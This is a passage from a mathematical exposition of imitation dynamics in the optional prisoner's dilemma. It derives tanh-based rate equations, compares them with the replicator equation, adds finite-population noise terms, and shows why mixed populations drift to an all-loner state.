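$$\dot{x} \approx -0.029, \qquad \dot{y} \approx +0.149, \qquad \dot{z} \approx -0.120.$$

In a population of 3,000 with 1,000 players of each type, the next 300 events would on average remove about 9 cooperators and 36 loners and add 45 defectors. Cooperators gain players from loners at this point, but they lose nearly twice as many to defectors.

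Without loners, $y = 1-x$ and the first equation reduces to

$$\dot{x} = x(1-x)\tanh\frac{\beta(\pi_C-\pi_D)}{2}.$$

Takiguchi and Nemoto (2026), in *Approximate master equations for the spatial public goods game*, derive the same equation for a group game by subtracting opposite flows, with $1/K$ in place of $\beta$. In their game, defectors always earn 1 more than cooperators because they save the contribution, so cooperation declines from any starting point. In the worked case, the defectors' lead is also constant when there are no loners, at 0.2. The cooperators' share then falls from 50% to 1% in about 6 units of time with $\beta = 10$ and about 46 with $\beta = 1$.

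### When imitation is weak

For small arguments, $\tanh(v) \approx v$. If $\beta$ times each payoff difference is small, the general equation becomes

$$\dot{x}_i \approx \frac{\beta}{2}\sum_j x_i x_j(\pi_i-\pi_j) = \frac{\beta}{2}\,x_i(\pi_i-\bar{\pi}),$$

because the shares sum to 1 and $\sum_j x_j\pi_j$ is the population average $\bar{\pi}$. This is the replicator equation with the clock running at $\beta/2$ times its usual speed. Some rules give it exactly, with no need for $\beta$ to be small. For instance, Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert (2005), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics*, obtained it from a copying probability that rises in a straight line with the payoff difference.

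The next table compares the approximation with the full equations at equal shares.

| | $\dot{x}$ | $\dot{y}$ | $\dot{z}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 1$, full equations | −0.00369 | 0.01847 | −0.01478 |
| $\beta = 1$, replicator approximation | −0.00370 | 0.01852 | −0.01481 |
| $\beta = 10$, full equations | −0.029 | 0.149 | −0.120 |
| $\beta = 10$, replicator approximation | −0.037 | 0.185 | −0.148 |

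At $\beta = 1$ the approximation and the full equations agree to within about 0.3%. At $\beta = 10$ the approximation overstates every rate by roughly a quarter. The error grows with $\beta$ because the approximate rates have no upper limit, while a share in the full equations can never change faster than $x_i(1-x_i)$.

The full equations can also move a population in a different direction from the replicator equation. *Pairwise Competition and the Replicator Equation* starts from a general equation in which the rate at which $i$ replaces $j$ may depend on both strategies. It obtains the replicator equation by assuming that this rate depends only on how well $i$ does. A strategy then grows whenever it earns more than average. Under the Fermi rule both payoffs matter, and tanh shrinks large differences more than small ones, so earning more than average no longer determines whether a strategy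 grows. For example, when the shares are 0.300 cooperators, 0.275 defectors and 0.425 loners, cooperators earn 0.3725 and the population average is 0.3733, so cooperation declines under the replicator equation. Under the full equations with $\beta = 10$, it grows slowly, at a rate of about 0.0015, because tanh reduces the effect of the cooperators' large deficit against defectors and there are many loners for them to convert.

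Such disagreements occur only when payoff differences are sizeable. Near the all-loner corner, these differences shrink as fewer people play, so the approximation improves even if $\beta$ stays at 10. With 8% cooperators, 2% defectors and 90% loners, the approximation overstates the growth of cooperation by about 2% and that of defection by less than 4%. The replicator equation is therefore accurate for any finite $\beta$ if the population is close enough to that corner.

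### The random term in a finite population

In a finite population the number of switches varies around its expected value. An event changes the number of cooperators when a cooperator becomes a defector or a loner, or the reverse. Since $p(u)+p(-u) = 1$, the flows in the two directions add up to $xy$ between cooperators and defectors and to $xz$ between cooperators and loners. The probability that an event changes the number of cooperators is therefore $xy+xz = x(1-x)$. This does not depend on $\beta$ or the payoffs, which affect only the direction of the switches.

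Each of these switches moves the share by $1/N$ and there are $N$ events in a unit of time, so variance builds up at a rate of $x(1-x)/N$. For two strategies, Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, combined this with the average motion in one equation:

$$\dot{x} = x(1-x)\tanh\left[\frac{\beta}{2}(\pi_C-\pi_D)\right]+\sqrt{\frac{x(1-x)}{N}}\;\xi.$$

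Here $\xi$ is white noise, a random input that is independent from one moment to the next and has variance one. The noise term vanishes at $x = 0$ and $x = 1$, as it must when imitation is the only source of change.

Strictly, the variance is independent of $\beta$ only if events arrive at random times, at an average rate of $N$ per unit. If exactly $N$ events occur in each unit, the variance per unit time is $[x(1-x)-\dot{x}^2]/N$, which depends slightly on $\beta$ through $\dot{x}$. The expansion in powers of $1/N$ above omits this correction. At equal shares with $\beta = 10$, it would reduce the variance by 10% for defectors and by less than half a percent for cooperators.

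With three strategies, the random changes in the shares are correlated, since a player who leaves one strategy joins another. Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert (2012), in *Stochastic differential equations for evolutionary dynamics with demographic noise and mutations*, describe them with a matrix of variances and covariances. Without random strategy changes it is

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\begin{pmatrix} x(1-x) & -xy \\ -xy & y(1-y)\end{pmatrix}.$$

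They found that this matrix doesn't depend on the game for any pairwise rule in which the probability that one player copies another and the probability of the reverse add up to a constant. They take the matrix square root to get the noise terms, and the resulting formulas are long even for three strategies.

The six switches suggest a simpler form with the same variances and covariances. It gives each pair of strategies its own independent noise source:

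$$\text{noise in } x:\ \sqrt{\tfrac{xy}{N}}\,\xi_1+\sqrt{\tfrac{xz}{N}}\,\xi_2,$$

$$\text{noise in } y:\ -\sqrt{\tfrac{xy}{N}}\,\xi_1+\sqrt{\tfrac{yz}{N}}\,\xi_3,$$

$$\text{noise in } z:\ -\sqrt{\tfrac{xz}{N}}\,\xi_2-\sqrt{\tfrac{yz}{N}}\,\xi_3.$$

Squaring the terms in the first line and adding them gives $(xy+xz)/N = x(1-x)/N$. The first two lines share only $\xi_1$, with opposite signs, so their covariance is $-xy/N$. The three lines sum to zero, so the shares always add up to 1.

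At equal shares, the standard deviation that accumulates over one unit of time is about $\sqrt{0.222/N}$, which is 0.047 for 100 players, 0.015 for 1,000 and 0.0005 for a million. The cooperators' average rate of change there is $-0.029$ with $\beta = 10$, so in a group of 100 chance could easily outweigh it for a while. With $\beta = 1$ the average rate is one-eighth as large but the noise is the same, so chance also shifts the shares considerably in a group of 1,000.

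Traulsen and his co-authors checked their equations on a rock-paper-scissors game with 1,000 players. The paths did not differ qualitatively from those in simulations that tracked every individual. The equations usually run faster than simulations because their computing time doesn't grow with the population. They are less accurate near the edges of the triangle, where a strategy is close to dying out. Shares in the equations vary smoothly, so a population of 1,000 can contain 0.3 of a cooperator, although a real population must have a whole number of them.

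### Common slips

The most damaging mistake is a wrong sign in the exponent. If $u$ is the model's payoff minus the player's own, the exponent is $-\beta u$. *The Cooperation Ceiling* (2026) puts the player's own payoff first and drops the minus sign, which gives the same rule. Mixing the two conventions reverses every rate, so at equal shares cooperation appears to grow at 0.029 and defection to shrink at 0.149. Traulsen and Hauert print their straight-line rule with the player's own payoff first and a plus sign, which would make players prefer to copy those who earn less. Their Fermi function a few lines later is correct. The printed straight-line rule also lacks a factor of 1/2 that the 2005 version has, and without it the probability can reach 1.5. A quick test is to insert a model who earns far more than the player and check that the probability of copying is close to 1.

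An overall factor of 2 in the equations changes the speed of the dynamics but not the paths or rest points. Sharma and colleagues include this factor, so with no bots present their rates at equal shares would be $-0.058$, $+0.299$ and $-0.241$. The factor appears when either member of a randomly drawn pair may copy the other. Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert (2006) note in *Coevolutionary dynamics in large, but finite populations* that this doubles the speed and raises the noise by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, exactly as if time ran twice as fast. Writing $\tanh(\beta u)$ instead of $\tanh(\beta u/2)$, however, doubles the imitation strength. The defectors' rate at equal shares would then be 0.204 instead of 0.149, and no rescaling of time would correct all three rates at once.

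The effect of a given $\beta$ depends on whether payoffs are summed or averaged. Szabó and Hauert sum payoffs from four partners, so their $K = 0.1$ corresponds to $\beta = 10$ for summed payoffs and $\beta = 40$ for average payoffs. Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco sum payoffs from everyone else in the population, so in one of their examples, with 20 players, $\beta = 0.1$ corresponds to $\beta = 1.9$ for average payoffs. If $\beta$ stays fixed while the population grows, summed payoff differences grow too, and players come closer to always copying the higher earner. *Mean-field imitation dynamics on fast assortative networks* (2026) avoids this by multiplying $\beta$ by $2/N$ before letting $N$ grow.

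The three rates must add up to zero, since every player who leaves one strategy joins another. Each net flow should therefore appear in exactly two of the equations, with opposite signs. If the loners' equation contained $\pi_C-\pi_L$ instead of $\pi_L-\pi_C$, the rates at equal shares would sum to 0.071, and the total population would grow by 7% per unit of time.

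## Finding where a large population ends up

The three equations give the direction and speed of change at every point of the triangle, so following them shows where a population settles. In the standard game, with $\sigma$ between $P$ and $R$, a large population that starts with some cooperators, defectors and loners always ends up with only loners, for any imitation strength above zero. Derivations and numbers below that have no citation come directly from the equations.

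### Along the edges

With $R = 1$, $S = -r$, $T = 1+r$ and $P = 0$, a single line describes each edge:

$$\text{no loners:}\quad \dot{y} = xy\tanh\frac{\beta r}{2},$$

$$\text{no cooperators:}\quad \dot{z} = yz\tanh\frac{\beta\sigma y}{2},$$

$$\text{no defectors:}\quad \dot{x} = xz\tanh\frac{\beta(1-\sigma)x}{2}.$$

All three right-hand sides are positive between the corners, which confirms the circuit from cooperators to defectors to loners and back, with no rest points on the way.

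The winning strategy's payoff advantage differs on each edge. Defectors earn $r$ more than cooperators, whatever the mix. Loners earn $\sigma y$ more than defectors, and this advantage is largest when nearly everyone defects. Cooperators earn $(1-\sigma)x$ more than loners, which is close to zero when cooperators are rare. The next table gives the per-capita growth rate of a rare strategy at each corner.

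| Corner | Rare strategy | Growth rate | With $\beta = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cooperators | Defectors | $\tanh[\beta(T-R)/2]$ | +0.762 |
| All cooperators | Loners | $\tanh[\beta(\sigma-R)/2]$ | −0.998 |
| All defectors | Cooperators | $\tanh[\beta(S-P)/2]$ | −0.762 |
| All defectors | Loners | $\tanh[\beta(\sigma-P)/2]$ | +0.905 |
| All loners | Cooperators or defectors | 0 | 0 |

The all-cooperator and all-defector corners each have one positive and one negative rate, so they are ordinary saddles. At the all-loner corner, where everyone ties, both rates are zero.

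This has a large effect on timing. Near a saddle, a rare strategy grows exponentially, so starting with a tenth as many newcomers costs only a few extra units of time. Near the all-loner corner, the cooperators' share grows at the rate $\frac{\beta}{2}(1-\sigma)x^2$, so starting with a tenth as many makes the wait about ten times as long. With $\beta = 10$, the times are:

| Newcomers | From 1% to 50% | From 0.1% to 50% |
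|---|---|---|
| Defectors among cooperators | 6.0 | 9.1 |
| Loners among defectors | 5.5 | 8.0 |
| Cooperators among loners | 30 | 288 |

### Why defectors always gain on cooperators

In the interior, cooperators can increase for a while by winning over loners. To see whether they can last, it helps to follow the ratio $y/x$ of defectors to cooperators instead of either share. Dividing the first two equations by $x$ and $y$ gives the growth rates per head:

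$$\frac{\dot{x}}{x} = -y\tanh\frac{\beta(\pi_D-\pi_C)}{2} + z\tanh\frac{\beta(\pi_C-\pi_L)}{2},$$

$$\frac{\dot{y}}{y} = x\tanh\frac{\beta(\pi_D-\pi_C)}{2} + z\tanh\frac{\beta(\pi_D-\pi_L)}{2}.$$

The growth rate of the ratio is the second line minus the first:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{y}{x} = (x+y)\tanh\frac{\beta(\pi_D-\pi_C)}{2} + z\left[\tanh\frac{\beta(\pi_D-\pi_L)}{2}-\tanh\frac{\beta(\pi_C-\pi_L)}{2}\right].$$

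The first term is positive because defectors earn $r(x+y)$ more than cooperators. The square bracket is positive because tanh is an increasing function and defectors' lead over loners is always greater than cooperators' lead. Defectors therefore gain both by converting cooperators directly and by either recruiting loners faster or losing players to them more slowly than cooperators do. At equal shares with $\beta = 10$, these effects contribute 0.39 and 0.15, so the ratio grows at a rate of about 0.54.

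The ratio $y/x$ therefore rises at every interior point. It would stay constant at a rest point and return to its starting value on a closed cycle, so the interior contains neither.

### Why the ratio leads to all loners

As $y/x$ rises, the fraction of participants who cooperate, $f = x/(x+y)$, falls. It can't go below zero, so it must approach some limit.

If this limit is below $\sigma/(1+r)$, which is 1/4 in the worked case, then from some moment on loners earn more than both other strategies and their share only rises. Their share can level off only as the population approaches a rest point, and the only rest point with any loners is the all-loner corner.

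If $f$ instead levels off at 1/4 or above, $y/x$ levels off too, so its growth rate must go to zero. Both terms in that rate are positive, so each must go to zero. The first term, $(x+y)\tanh[\beta r(x+y)/2]$, goes to zero only if $x+y$ does, which again leaves only loners.

The argument covers the weak prisoner's dilemma with small changes, and the result there agrees with what Szabó and Hauert found numerically.

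*Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, a survey by Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), gives two general theorems that come close to this result. By the first, every path of the replicator equation goes to the boundary if there is no interior rest point. But the theorem doesn't identify which part of the boundary, and the tanh equations reduce to the replicator equation only when imitation is weak. By the second, imitation of this kind eliminates any strategy that another single strategy strictly dominates. This doesn't rule out cooperation, because cooperators and defectors both earn $\sigma$ against a loner, so defection doesn't strictly dominate. The direct argument avoids these limitations. The only property of tanh it uses is that the net flow between two strategies rises with the payoff difference, so it works for any imitation rule with that property.

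### An unstable state that attracts

Every population that includes both defectors and loners moves to the all-loner corner. Populations of cooperators mixed with only defectors or only loners move to other corners.

Whether the corner is also stable is a separate question. The usual test is to look at the growth rates of rare strategies, but at this corner both are zero and the test is inconclusive. Stella and Bauso (2023), in *The impact of irrational behaviors in the optional prisoner's dilemma*, found the same two zeros in a version where payoffs depend on the state of a shared environment, and called the all-abstain state marginally stable. In the game with fixed payoffs, the next terms in the expansion settle the matter. Near the corner, the share of participants changes at the rate

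$$\frac{d}{dt}(x+y) \approx \frac{\beta}{2}(x+y)^2(f-\sigma).$$

Average payoffs explain the bracket. A game yields a total of 2 for two cooperators, 1 for a cooperator and a defector, and 0 for two defectors, so the average payoff per player is $f$. When $f$ exceeds $\sigma$, participants earn more on average than loners, and participation grows.

Populations with $f$ above $\sigma$ exist arbitrarily close to the corner. Even a population of 99.99% loners can move far from it if nearly all the other players are cooperators, so the corner is unstable. But $f$ keeps falling, so every burst of participation eventually ends.

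Hofbauer and Sigmund's general results are consistent with this. Any rest point that an interior path approaches must be a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no player would gain by switching alone. All cooperators is not a Nash equilibrium because a player would gain by defecting, and neither is all defectors because a player would gain by staying out. All loners is a Nash equilibrium, but a player who switches alone can do equally well, so the equilibrium need not be stable.

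The return to the corner is slow. Once cooperators are scarce, the defectors' share follows

$$\dot{y} \approx -\frac{\beta}{2}(\sigma-P)\,y^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad y \approx \frac{2}{\beta(\sigma-P)\,t}$$

after a long time $t$. With $\beta = 10$ in the worked case, this is $0.67/t$, so defectors fall to 1% after about 67 units of time and to 0.1% after about 667. Cooperators disappear faster, roughly in proportion to $t^{-5/3}$, because $f$ is shrinking as well.

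With $\beta = 0.1$, a population that starts from equal shares still contains about 12% defectors after 1,000 units of time. The shares change so slowly by then that someone solving the equations numerically could easily mistake the result for a stable mixture of defectors and loners.

### The exact paths when imitation is weak

When $\beta$ is small, the tanh equations become the replicator equation multiplied by $\beta/2$, and the paths have an exact formula. The derivation replaces the three shares with $f$ and $z$, as Hauert and colleagues did for their group game.

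Cooperators earn $r(1-z)$ less than defectors, which determines how fast $f$ falls. The population average exceeds the loner payoff by $(1-z)^2(f-\sigma)$, since both players must be participants for a game to take place. The replicator equation then gives

$$\dot{f} = -\frac{\beta}{2}\,r\,f(1-f)(1-z), \qquad \dot{z} = -\frac{\beta}{2}\,z(1-z)^2(f-\sigma).$$

Dividing the second equation by the first removes time and $\beta$ and leaves an equation for the path alone:

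$$\frac{dz}{df} = \frac{z(1-z)(f-\sigma)}{r\,f(1-f)}.$$

Moving everything with $z$ to the left and splitting the right-hand side into partial fractions gives

$$\frac{dz}{z(1-z)} = \frac{1}{r}\left[-\frac{\sigma}{f}+\frac{1-\sigma}{1-f}\right]df.$$

Both sides can now be integrated, with the result

$$\ln\frac{z}{1-z} = -\frac{\sigma}{r}\ln f-\frac{1-\sigma}{r}\ln(1-f)+\text{constant}.$$

Taking exponentials shows that the quantity

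$$H = \frac{z}{1-z}\;f^{\,\sigma/r}\,(1-f)^{(1-\sigma)/r}$$

keeps the same value along each path. The product of the two powers of $f$ and $1-f$ is largest at $f = \sigma$, so $z$ is smallest there. Loners are therefore fewest at the moment when the average payoff from a game equals what a loner gets.

The formula also shows the shape of the paths. The product of powers approaches zero as $f$ approaches either 1 or 0, so $z$ must approach 1 at both ends. Each path is a loop that leaves the all-loner corner with mostly cooperators taking part and returns with mostly defectors. *The Dynamics of Public Goods* (Hauert, Haiden and Sigmund, 2004) describes the same kind of loop for group games with $M$ up to 2.

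### The worked case from equal shares

In the worked case, the exponents are $\sigma/r = 1.5$ and $(1-\sigma)/r = 3.5$. Equal shares mean $z/(1-z) = 0.5$ and $f = 0.5$, so

$$H = 0.5 \times 0.5^{1.5} \times 0.5^{3.5} = 0.5^6 \approx 0.0156.$$

At $f = 0.3$, the product of powers is $0.3^{1.5}\times 0.7^{3.5} \approx 0.0472$. Dividing 0.0156 by this gives $z/(1-z) \approx 0.331$, so the loners' share never falls below 24.9%.

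The table shows the whole path. Its times come from integrating the equation for $\dot{f}$ with $\beta = 1$, where the approximation is very close.

| Time | $f$ | Cooperators | Defectors | Loners | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.389 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 0.292 | 0.438 | 0.270 | 0.353 |
| 12 | 0.30 | 0.225 | 0.526 | 0.249 | 0.300 |
| 19 | 0.20 | 0.145 | 0.579 | 0.276 | 0.248 |
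| 31 | 0.10 | 0.058 | 0.525 | 0.417 | 0.232 |
| 167 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.058 | 0.942 | 0.299 |

Cooperators decline from the start. Defectors grow at the expense of both other strategies until time 12. After that, they mostly replace cooperators while losing players to the loners. Defectors peak at about 58% of the population, and loners reach 99% at about time 740. For most of the return to loners, the average player earns less than a loner, and the average payoff falls as low as about 0.23. The population finally earns 0.3 per player, which is more than the 0 it would earn if everyone were forced to play but far less than the 1 it would earn under full cooperation.

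When the dilemma is milder, loners decline further before they recover, but the population still ends up in the same state. If $r$ is 0.05 instead of 0.2, loners fall to about 9% before recovering. Lowering $\sigma$ to 0.1 with $r = 0.2$ has a similar effect, and loners fall to about 7%. If $\sigma$ is 0.5 or more, loners increase from the beginning, because $f$ starts at or below $\sigma$.

Paths that start near the all-loner corner show how much the mix of participants matters. In each of these cases, at least 90% of the population are loners at first:

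| Starting shares of C, D, L | $f$ at the start | Lowest share of loners |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05, 0.05, 0.90 | 0.50 | 86% |
| 0.08, 0.02, 0.90 | 0.80 | 33% |
| 0.0099, 0.0001, 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.02% |

The last row corresponds to 99 cooperators and one defector among 9,900 loners. By the formula, cooperators spread until they make up about 87% of the population. Defectors then displace them, and the number of loners falls to about 2 of the 10,000 players before loners take over again. The population completes almost a full circuit around the edges of the triangle, but only once. When it returns to the loner corner, hardly any of its few participants are cooperators, and imitation can only lower their share further. Another rise in cooperation would need new cooperators from outside the imitation process, such as from random strategy changes.

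### How the outcome depends on the loner payoff

The exponents in $H$ also show what happens when $\sigma$ lies outside the usual range. In every case, $f$ falls towards zero. If $\sigma$ is positive, $f^{\sigma/r}$ also shrinks to zero, so $z/(1-z)$ must grow without limit to keep $H$ constant. If $\sigma$ is negative, $f^{\sigma/r}$ grows without limit, so $z/(1-z)$ must shrink to zero and the loners disappear.

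| Loner payoff | Where mixed populations end up | All-loner state |
|---|---|---|
| Below $P$ | All defectors | Unstable; does not attract them |
| Between $P$ and $R$ | All loners | Attracts them, but unstable |
| Above $R$ | All loners | Attracts them and is stable |

The same classification holds at any positive $\beta$. With $\sigma$ below $P$, defectors earn more than both other strategies at every point, so their share rises relative to each. With $\sigma$ above $R$, the earlier argument from the falling value of $f$ still applies, but $f$ can never exceed $\sigma$. Participation therefore always shrinks near the all-loner corner and no bursts occur, even if all participants are cooperators.

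If $\sigma$ equals $P$ exactly, defectors and loners earn the same once the cooperators are gone, and the population stops at a mixture that depends on where it started. Starting from equal shares under weak imitation, it ends up with about 98.5% defectors and 1.5% loners. If $\sigma$ is slightly above $P$, loners take over, but very slowly. With $\sigma = 0.01$ and $\beta = 10$, defectors would take about 2,000 units of time to fall to 1%.

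If $\sigma$ equals $R$, mixed populations still end up with only loners. Cooperators and loners earn the same when there are no defectors, so every mixture of those two is a rest point.

### Why people often expect coexistence

In pairwise games in a well-mixed population, cooperators, defectors and loners do not coexist by displacing each other in turn, although many papers on this game state or imply that they do.

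The mistake can come from carrying over a result from a different game. In *Evolutionary hypergame dynamics*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe the pairwise game and write that standard replicator dynamics in a well-mixed population show cyclic dominance much like rock-paper-scissors. They cite the 2002 *Science* paper, which is about public goods games in larger groups. Sharma and colleagues also begin by saying generally that the loner option allows coexistence in well-mixed populations, but they immediately restrict this to the public goods game.

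Sharma and colleagues add that cooperators must reach a certain level before they can displace loners. In the equations, this depends on the fraction of participants who cooperate, which must exceed $5/12$ in the worked case, not on the number of participants.

Comparing the three strategies two at a time can't establish on its own that they coexist. The comparisons are the same in a well-mixed population, where coexistence fails, as on a square lattice, where the review *Evolutionary games on graphs* shows all three strategies coexisting. *A novel route to cyclic dominance in voluntary social dilemmas* (2020) makes these comparisons and calls it a fair guess that cyclic dominance may emerge, especially when players have fixed positions, and this guess is sound for lattices.

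The name of the revision rule can also mislead. Stella and Bauso report that under "pairwise comparison dynamics" all paths lead to a mixed population. Their game includes feedback from the environment. Their players also compare the payoffs of strategies directly instead of copying another player, so they can adopt a strategy that nobody currently uses.

A standard test for rock-paper-scissors games, which Hofbauer and Sigmund credit to Zeeman, can give the wrong answer if applied carelessly. In these games, each strategy beats one of the others and loses to the third. The test first subtracts a constant from each column of the payoff matrix so that every strategy earns 0 against itself, then compares the product of the three winning payoffs with the product of the three losses. If the winning product is larger, the population settles at a stable mixture. If it is smaller, the population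 spirals out to the edges, and if the two are equal, it circles forever.

For the worked case, the adjusted matrix is

| Own move | Against a cooperator | Against a defector | Against a loner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 0 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Defect | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Stay out | −0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |

The winning payoffs are 0.2, 0.3 and 0, and the losses are 0.7, 0.2 and 0. The last column contains only zeros because cooperators and defectors both tie with loners. The theorem requires all six numbers to be strictly positive, so we can't use it to predict endless cycles from the fact that both products are zero.

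The outcome depends on cooperators and defectors earning the same payoff against a loner. If a cooperator got 0.33 and a defector got 0.29, instead of 0.30 each, the product of the winning payoffs would be $0.2 \times 0.3 \times 0.03 = 0.0018$, and the product of the losses would be $0.7 \times 0.2 \times 0.01 = 0.0014$. Under the replicator equation, every mixed population would then settle at about 5% cooperators, 12% defectors and 83% loners.

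## Choosing the imitation strength and seeing what it changes

The standard game leads every population containing both defectors and loners to the all-loner state at any positive $\beta$. The choice of $\beta$ still affects how long the population takes to get there and how many players take part along the way. It also determines how much it matters whether players compare long-run averages or single results. As before, figures for the worked case come directly from the equations unless the text names a source.

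### A value of β needs a payoff scale

Since only the product of $\beta$ and the payoff difference matters, a practical way to choose $\beta$ is to decide with what probability $p$ a player should copy someone who earns an amount $u$ more, and then solve the Fermi function:

$$\beta = \frac{1}{u}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

In the worked case, the natural reference is $u = 0.2$, the defectors' lead over cooperators when there are no loners.

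| Probability of copying a player who earns 0.2 more | $\beta$ |
|---|---|
| 0.55 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 5.5 |
| 0.88 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 14.7 |

Converting between papers mostly means replacing $1/K$ or $1/\kappa$ with $\beta$. However, *Cooperative bots exhibit nuanced effects on cooperation across strategic frameworks* (2024) misprints the limit of random copying as $1/\kappa \to \infty$, when it should be $1/\kappa \to 0$. *Fairness and Deception in Human Interactions with Artificial Agents* (2023) uses $\sigma$ for $\beta$, and this $\sigma$ is not the loner payoff.

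The letter $w$ can be confusing because some papers use it for $\beta$ in the Fermi function. In the Moran process, where players reproduce instead of imitating, $w$ usually appears in the fitness formula $1 - w + w\pi$ and can't exceed 1. Traulsen and colleagues showed that $w$ and $\beta$ play the same role when both are small, but this correspondence doesn't hold for $\beta = 10$.

### From proportional imitation to imitating the better

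The replicator equation describes weak Fermi imitation approximately and proportional imitation exactly. In *Why Imitate, and if so, How?* (1996), a working paper that became a journal article in 1998, the economist Karl Schlag gave a reason why people might use the proportional rule. He considered players who repeatedly choose between actions with uncertain payoffs. After each round, a player sees the action and latest payoff of one other player, and remembers nothing from earlier rounds. Schlag looked for rules that never lower a player's expected payoff, whatever each action's payoff probabilities are.

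Under such rules, when two players with different actions observe each other, the probability that one switches minus the probability that the other does must be proportional to the difference in their payoffs. On average, the net switching towards an action is then proportional to its true advantage, even though each player sees only one noisy result. Under the best rule of this kind, a player never copies someone who did worse, and copies someone who did better with a probability proportional to the difference in payoffs.

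The simpler rule of always copying a player who did better fails Schlag's test. Suppose a safe action always yields 0.5, and a risky one yields 0.6 with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise. The risky action averages 0.48, but when users of the two actions meet, the risky one has done better 80% of the time, so it spreads. Under proportional imitation, the risky action's rare large losses (0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10) outweigh its frequent small wins (0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08), so the safe action spreads.

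In Schlag's basic setting, an action's payoffs don't depend on what others do, so the argument doesn't show that proportional imitation is good for a population playing a prisoner's dilemma. In the worked case, where payoffs depend on others' actions, a population that starts from equal shares ends up with a lower average payoff than it had at first.

As $\beta$ goes to infinity, the Fermi rule becomes "imitate the better". If players compare average payoffs, each tanh in the equations turns into $+1$ or $-1$, and a strategy's share grows at the rate

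$$\dot{x}_i = x_i\,(\text{share of players earning less} - \text{share of players earning more}).$$

A strategy therefore grows if it outearns more players than outearn it. Under the replicator equation, it grows if it earns more than the population average. At equal shares in the worked case, cooperators earn less than the average but sit exactly in the middle of the ranking, so the two rules give different results:

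| Rule | $\dot{x}$ | $\dot{y}$ | $\dot{z}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator equation, scaled by $\beta/2 = 5$ | −0.037 | 0.185 | −0.148 |
| Fermi rule, $\beta = 10$ | −0.029 | 0.149 | −0.120 |
| Fermi rule, $\beta = 30$ | −0.022 | 0.218 | −0.195 |
| Fermi rule, infinite $\beta$ | 0 | 0.222 | −0.222 |

The imitation strength $\beta$ changes the path as well as the speed, because the four rows are not all multiples of one another. The first two nearly are, and in both a fifth of the defectors' net gain comes from cooperators and the rest from loners. The cooperators' share falls to a tenth at $\beta = 30$ and to zero at infinite $\beta$.

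The bend is larger for populations that start near the all-loner corner. From 8% cooperators, 2% defectors and 90% loners, the loners' share falls to 33% under the replicator equation but to 13% under "imitate the better". At first, both cooperators and defectors earn more than loners, but defectors have the larger lead, so they recruit loners faster under the replicator equation. Under "imitate the better", any lead is enough, so both recruit equally fast. Defectors then gain on cooperators only by converting them directly, which is rare while most players are loners, so cooperation has more time to spread before defectors catch up.

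The population also returns to the corner much faster when $\beta$ is infinite. From equal shares, loners reach 99% of the population after about 7 units of time, compared with roughly 75 at $\beta = 10$ and 740 at $\beta = 1$. The last participants disappear exponentially because players respond fully to payoff differences of any size, whereas at any finite $\beta$ their response weakens as the differences shrink near the corner.

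Hauert and colleagues point out that, in this limit, the right-hand sides of the equations are discontinuous wherever two strategies swap places in the ranking. In the worked case, this happens when cooperators make up 5/12 of the participants and again when they make up 1/4.

### What β leaves unchanged

The rest points are the same for every finite $\beta$ above zero, because they are the populations in which all the strategies present earn equal payoffs, and that condition doesn't depend on $\beta$. Every net flow is zero in such a population. If the payoffs differ, the strategy with the highest payoff gains players from all the others, so the population can't be at rest.

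Their local stability is usually the same too. Near a mixed rest point, the payoffs of the strategies present are almost equal, and for small differences

$$\tanh\frac{\beta u}{2} = \frac{\beta u}{2} - \frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{\beta u}{2}\right)^3 + \dots$$

The first term is the replicator equation running at $\beta/2$ times its usual speed. If nearby populations approach or move away from a rest point at a definite rate under that equation, the much smaller cubic term can't reverse their direction. A strategy missing at the rest point can invade if it would earn more than those present, and tanh preserves the sign of that payoff difference.

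In the earlier example, where a cooperator got 0.33 from a loner and a defector got 0.29, the mixture of about 5% cooperators, 12% defectors and 83% loners is a locally stable rest point at every finite $\beta$. In the game with exiters, when there are no defectors, cooperators spread only if they make up more than 30% of the population, again at every finite $\beta$. Changing $\beta$ can still alter the path of a population that starts far from a rest point, and in a game with several stable states it could change which one the population reaches.

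Neutral cycles are an exception. In some games, including the group game with loners when contributions are multiplied by more than 2, populations follow closed loops under the replicator equation. The linear term then moves the population neither inward nor outward, so the cubic term can determine whether it spirals in or out. A closed loop under the replicator equation is therefore weak evidence about what happens under another imitation rule.

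The all-loner corner of the standard game also has growth rates of zero, but the earlier expansion near it showed that the corner is unstable for every finite $\beta > 0$.

### Reproduction is not interchangeable with imitation

In the Moran process, players reproduce in proportion to their fitness and each offspring replaces a random player. *Fitness-based models and pairwise comparison models of evolutionary games are typically different* (Wu, Bauer and colleagues, 2015) tests whether this process is equivalent to pairwise imitation with the same $\beta$. For two strategies, it compares fixation probabilities, the chance that a single newcomer's strategy takes over the population.

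This probability depends only on the chance that the newcomer's strategy loses a player in the next event divided by the chance that it gains one. In the reproduction model, this ratio is the residents' fitness divided by the newcomers'. Under the Fermi rule, it is $e^{-\beta u}$, where $u$ is the newcomers' payoff advantage. The two ratios are equal for every game and every $\beta$ if fitness is $e^{\beta\pi}$, because dividing one exponential by another leaves only the payoff difference. Wu and colleagues proved that this is the only matching pair, provided that imitation depends only on payoff differences and the probabilities of copying in the two directions add up to 1.

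The most common choice, the linear fitness $1 + \beta\pi$, has no imitation rule based on payoff differences that matches it in every game. With payoffs of 0.5 for the newcomer's strategy and 0.3 for the residents', the ratios are:

| $\beta$ | Linear fitness | Fermi rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.981 | 0.980 |
| 1 | 0.867 | 0.819 |
| 10 | 0.667 | 0.135 |
| Infinite | 0.600 | 0 |

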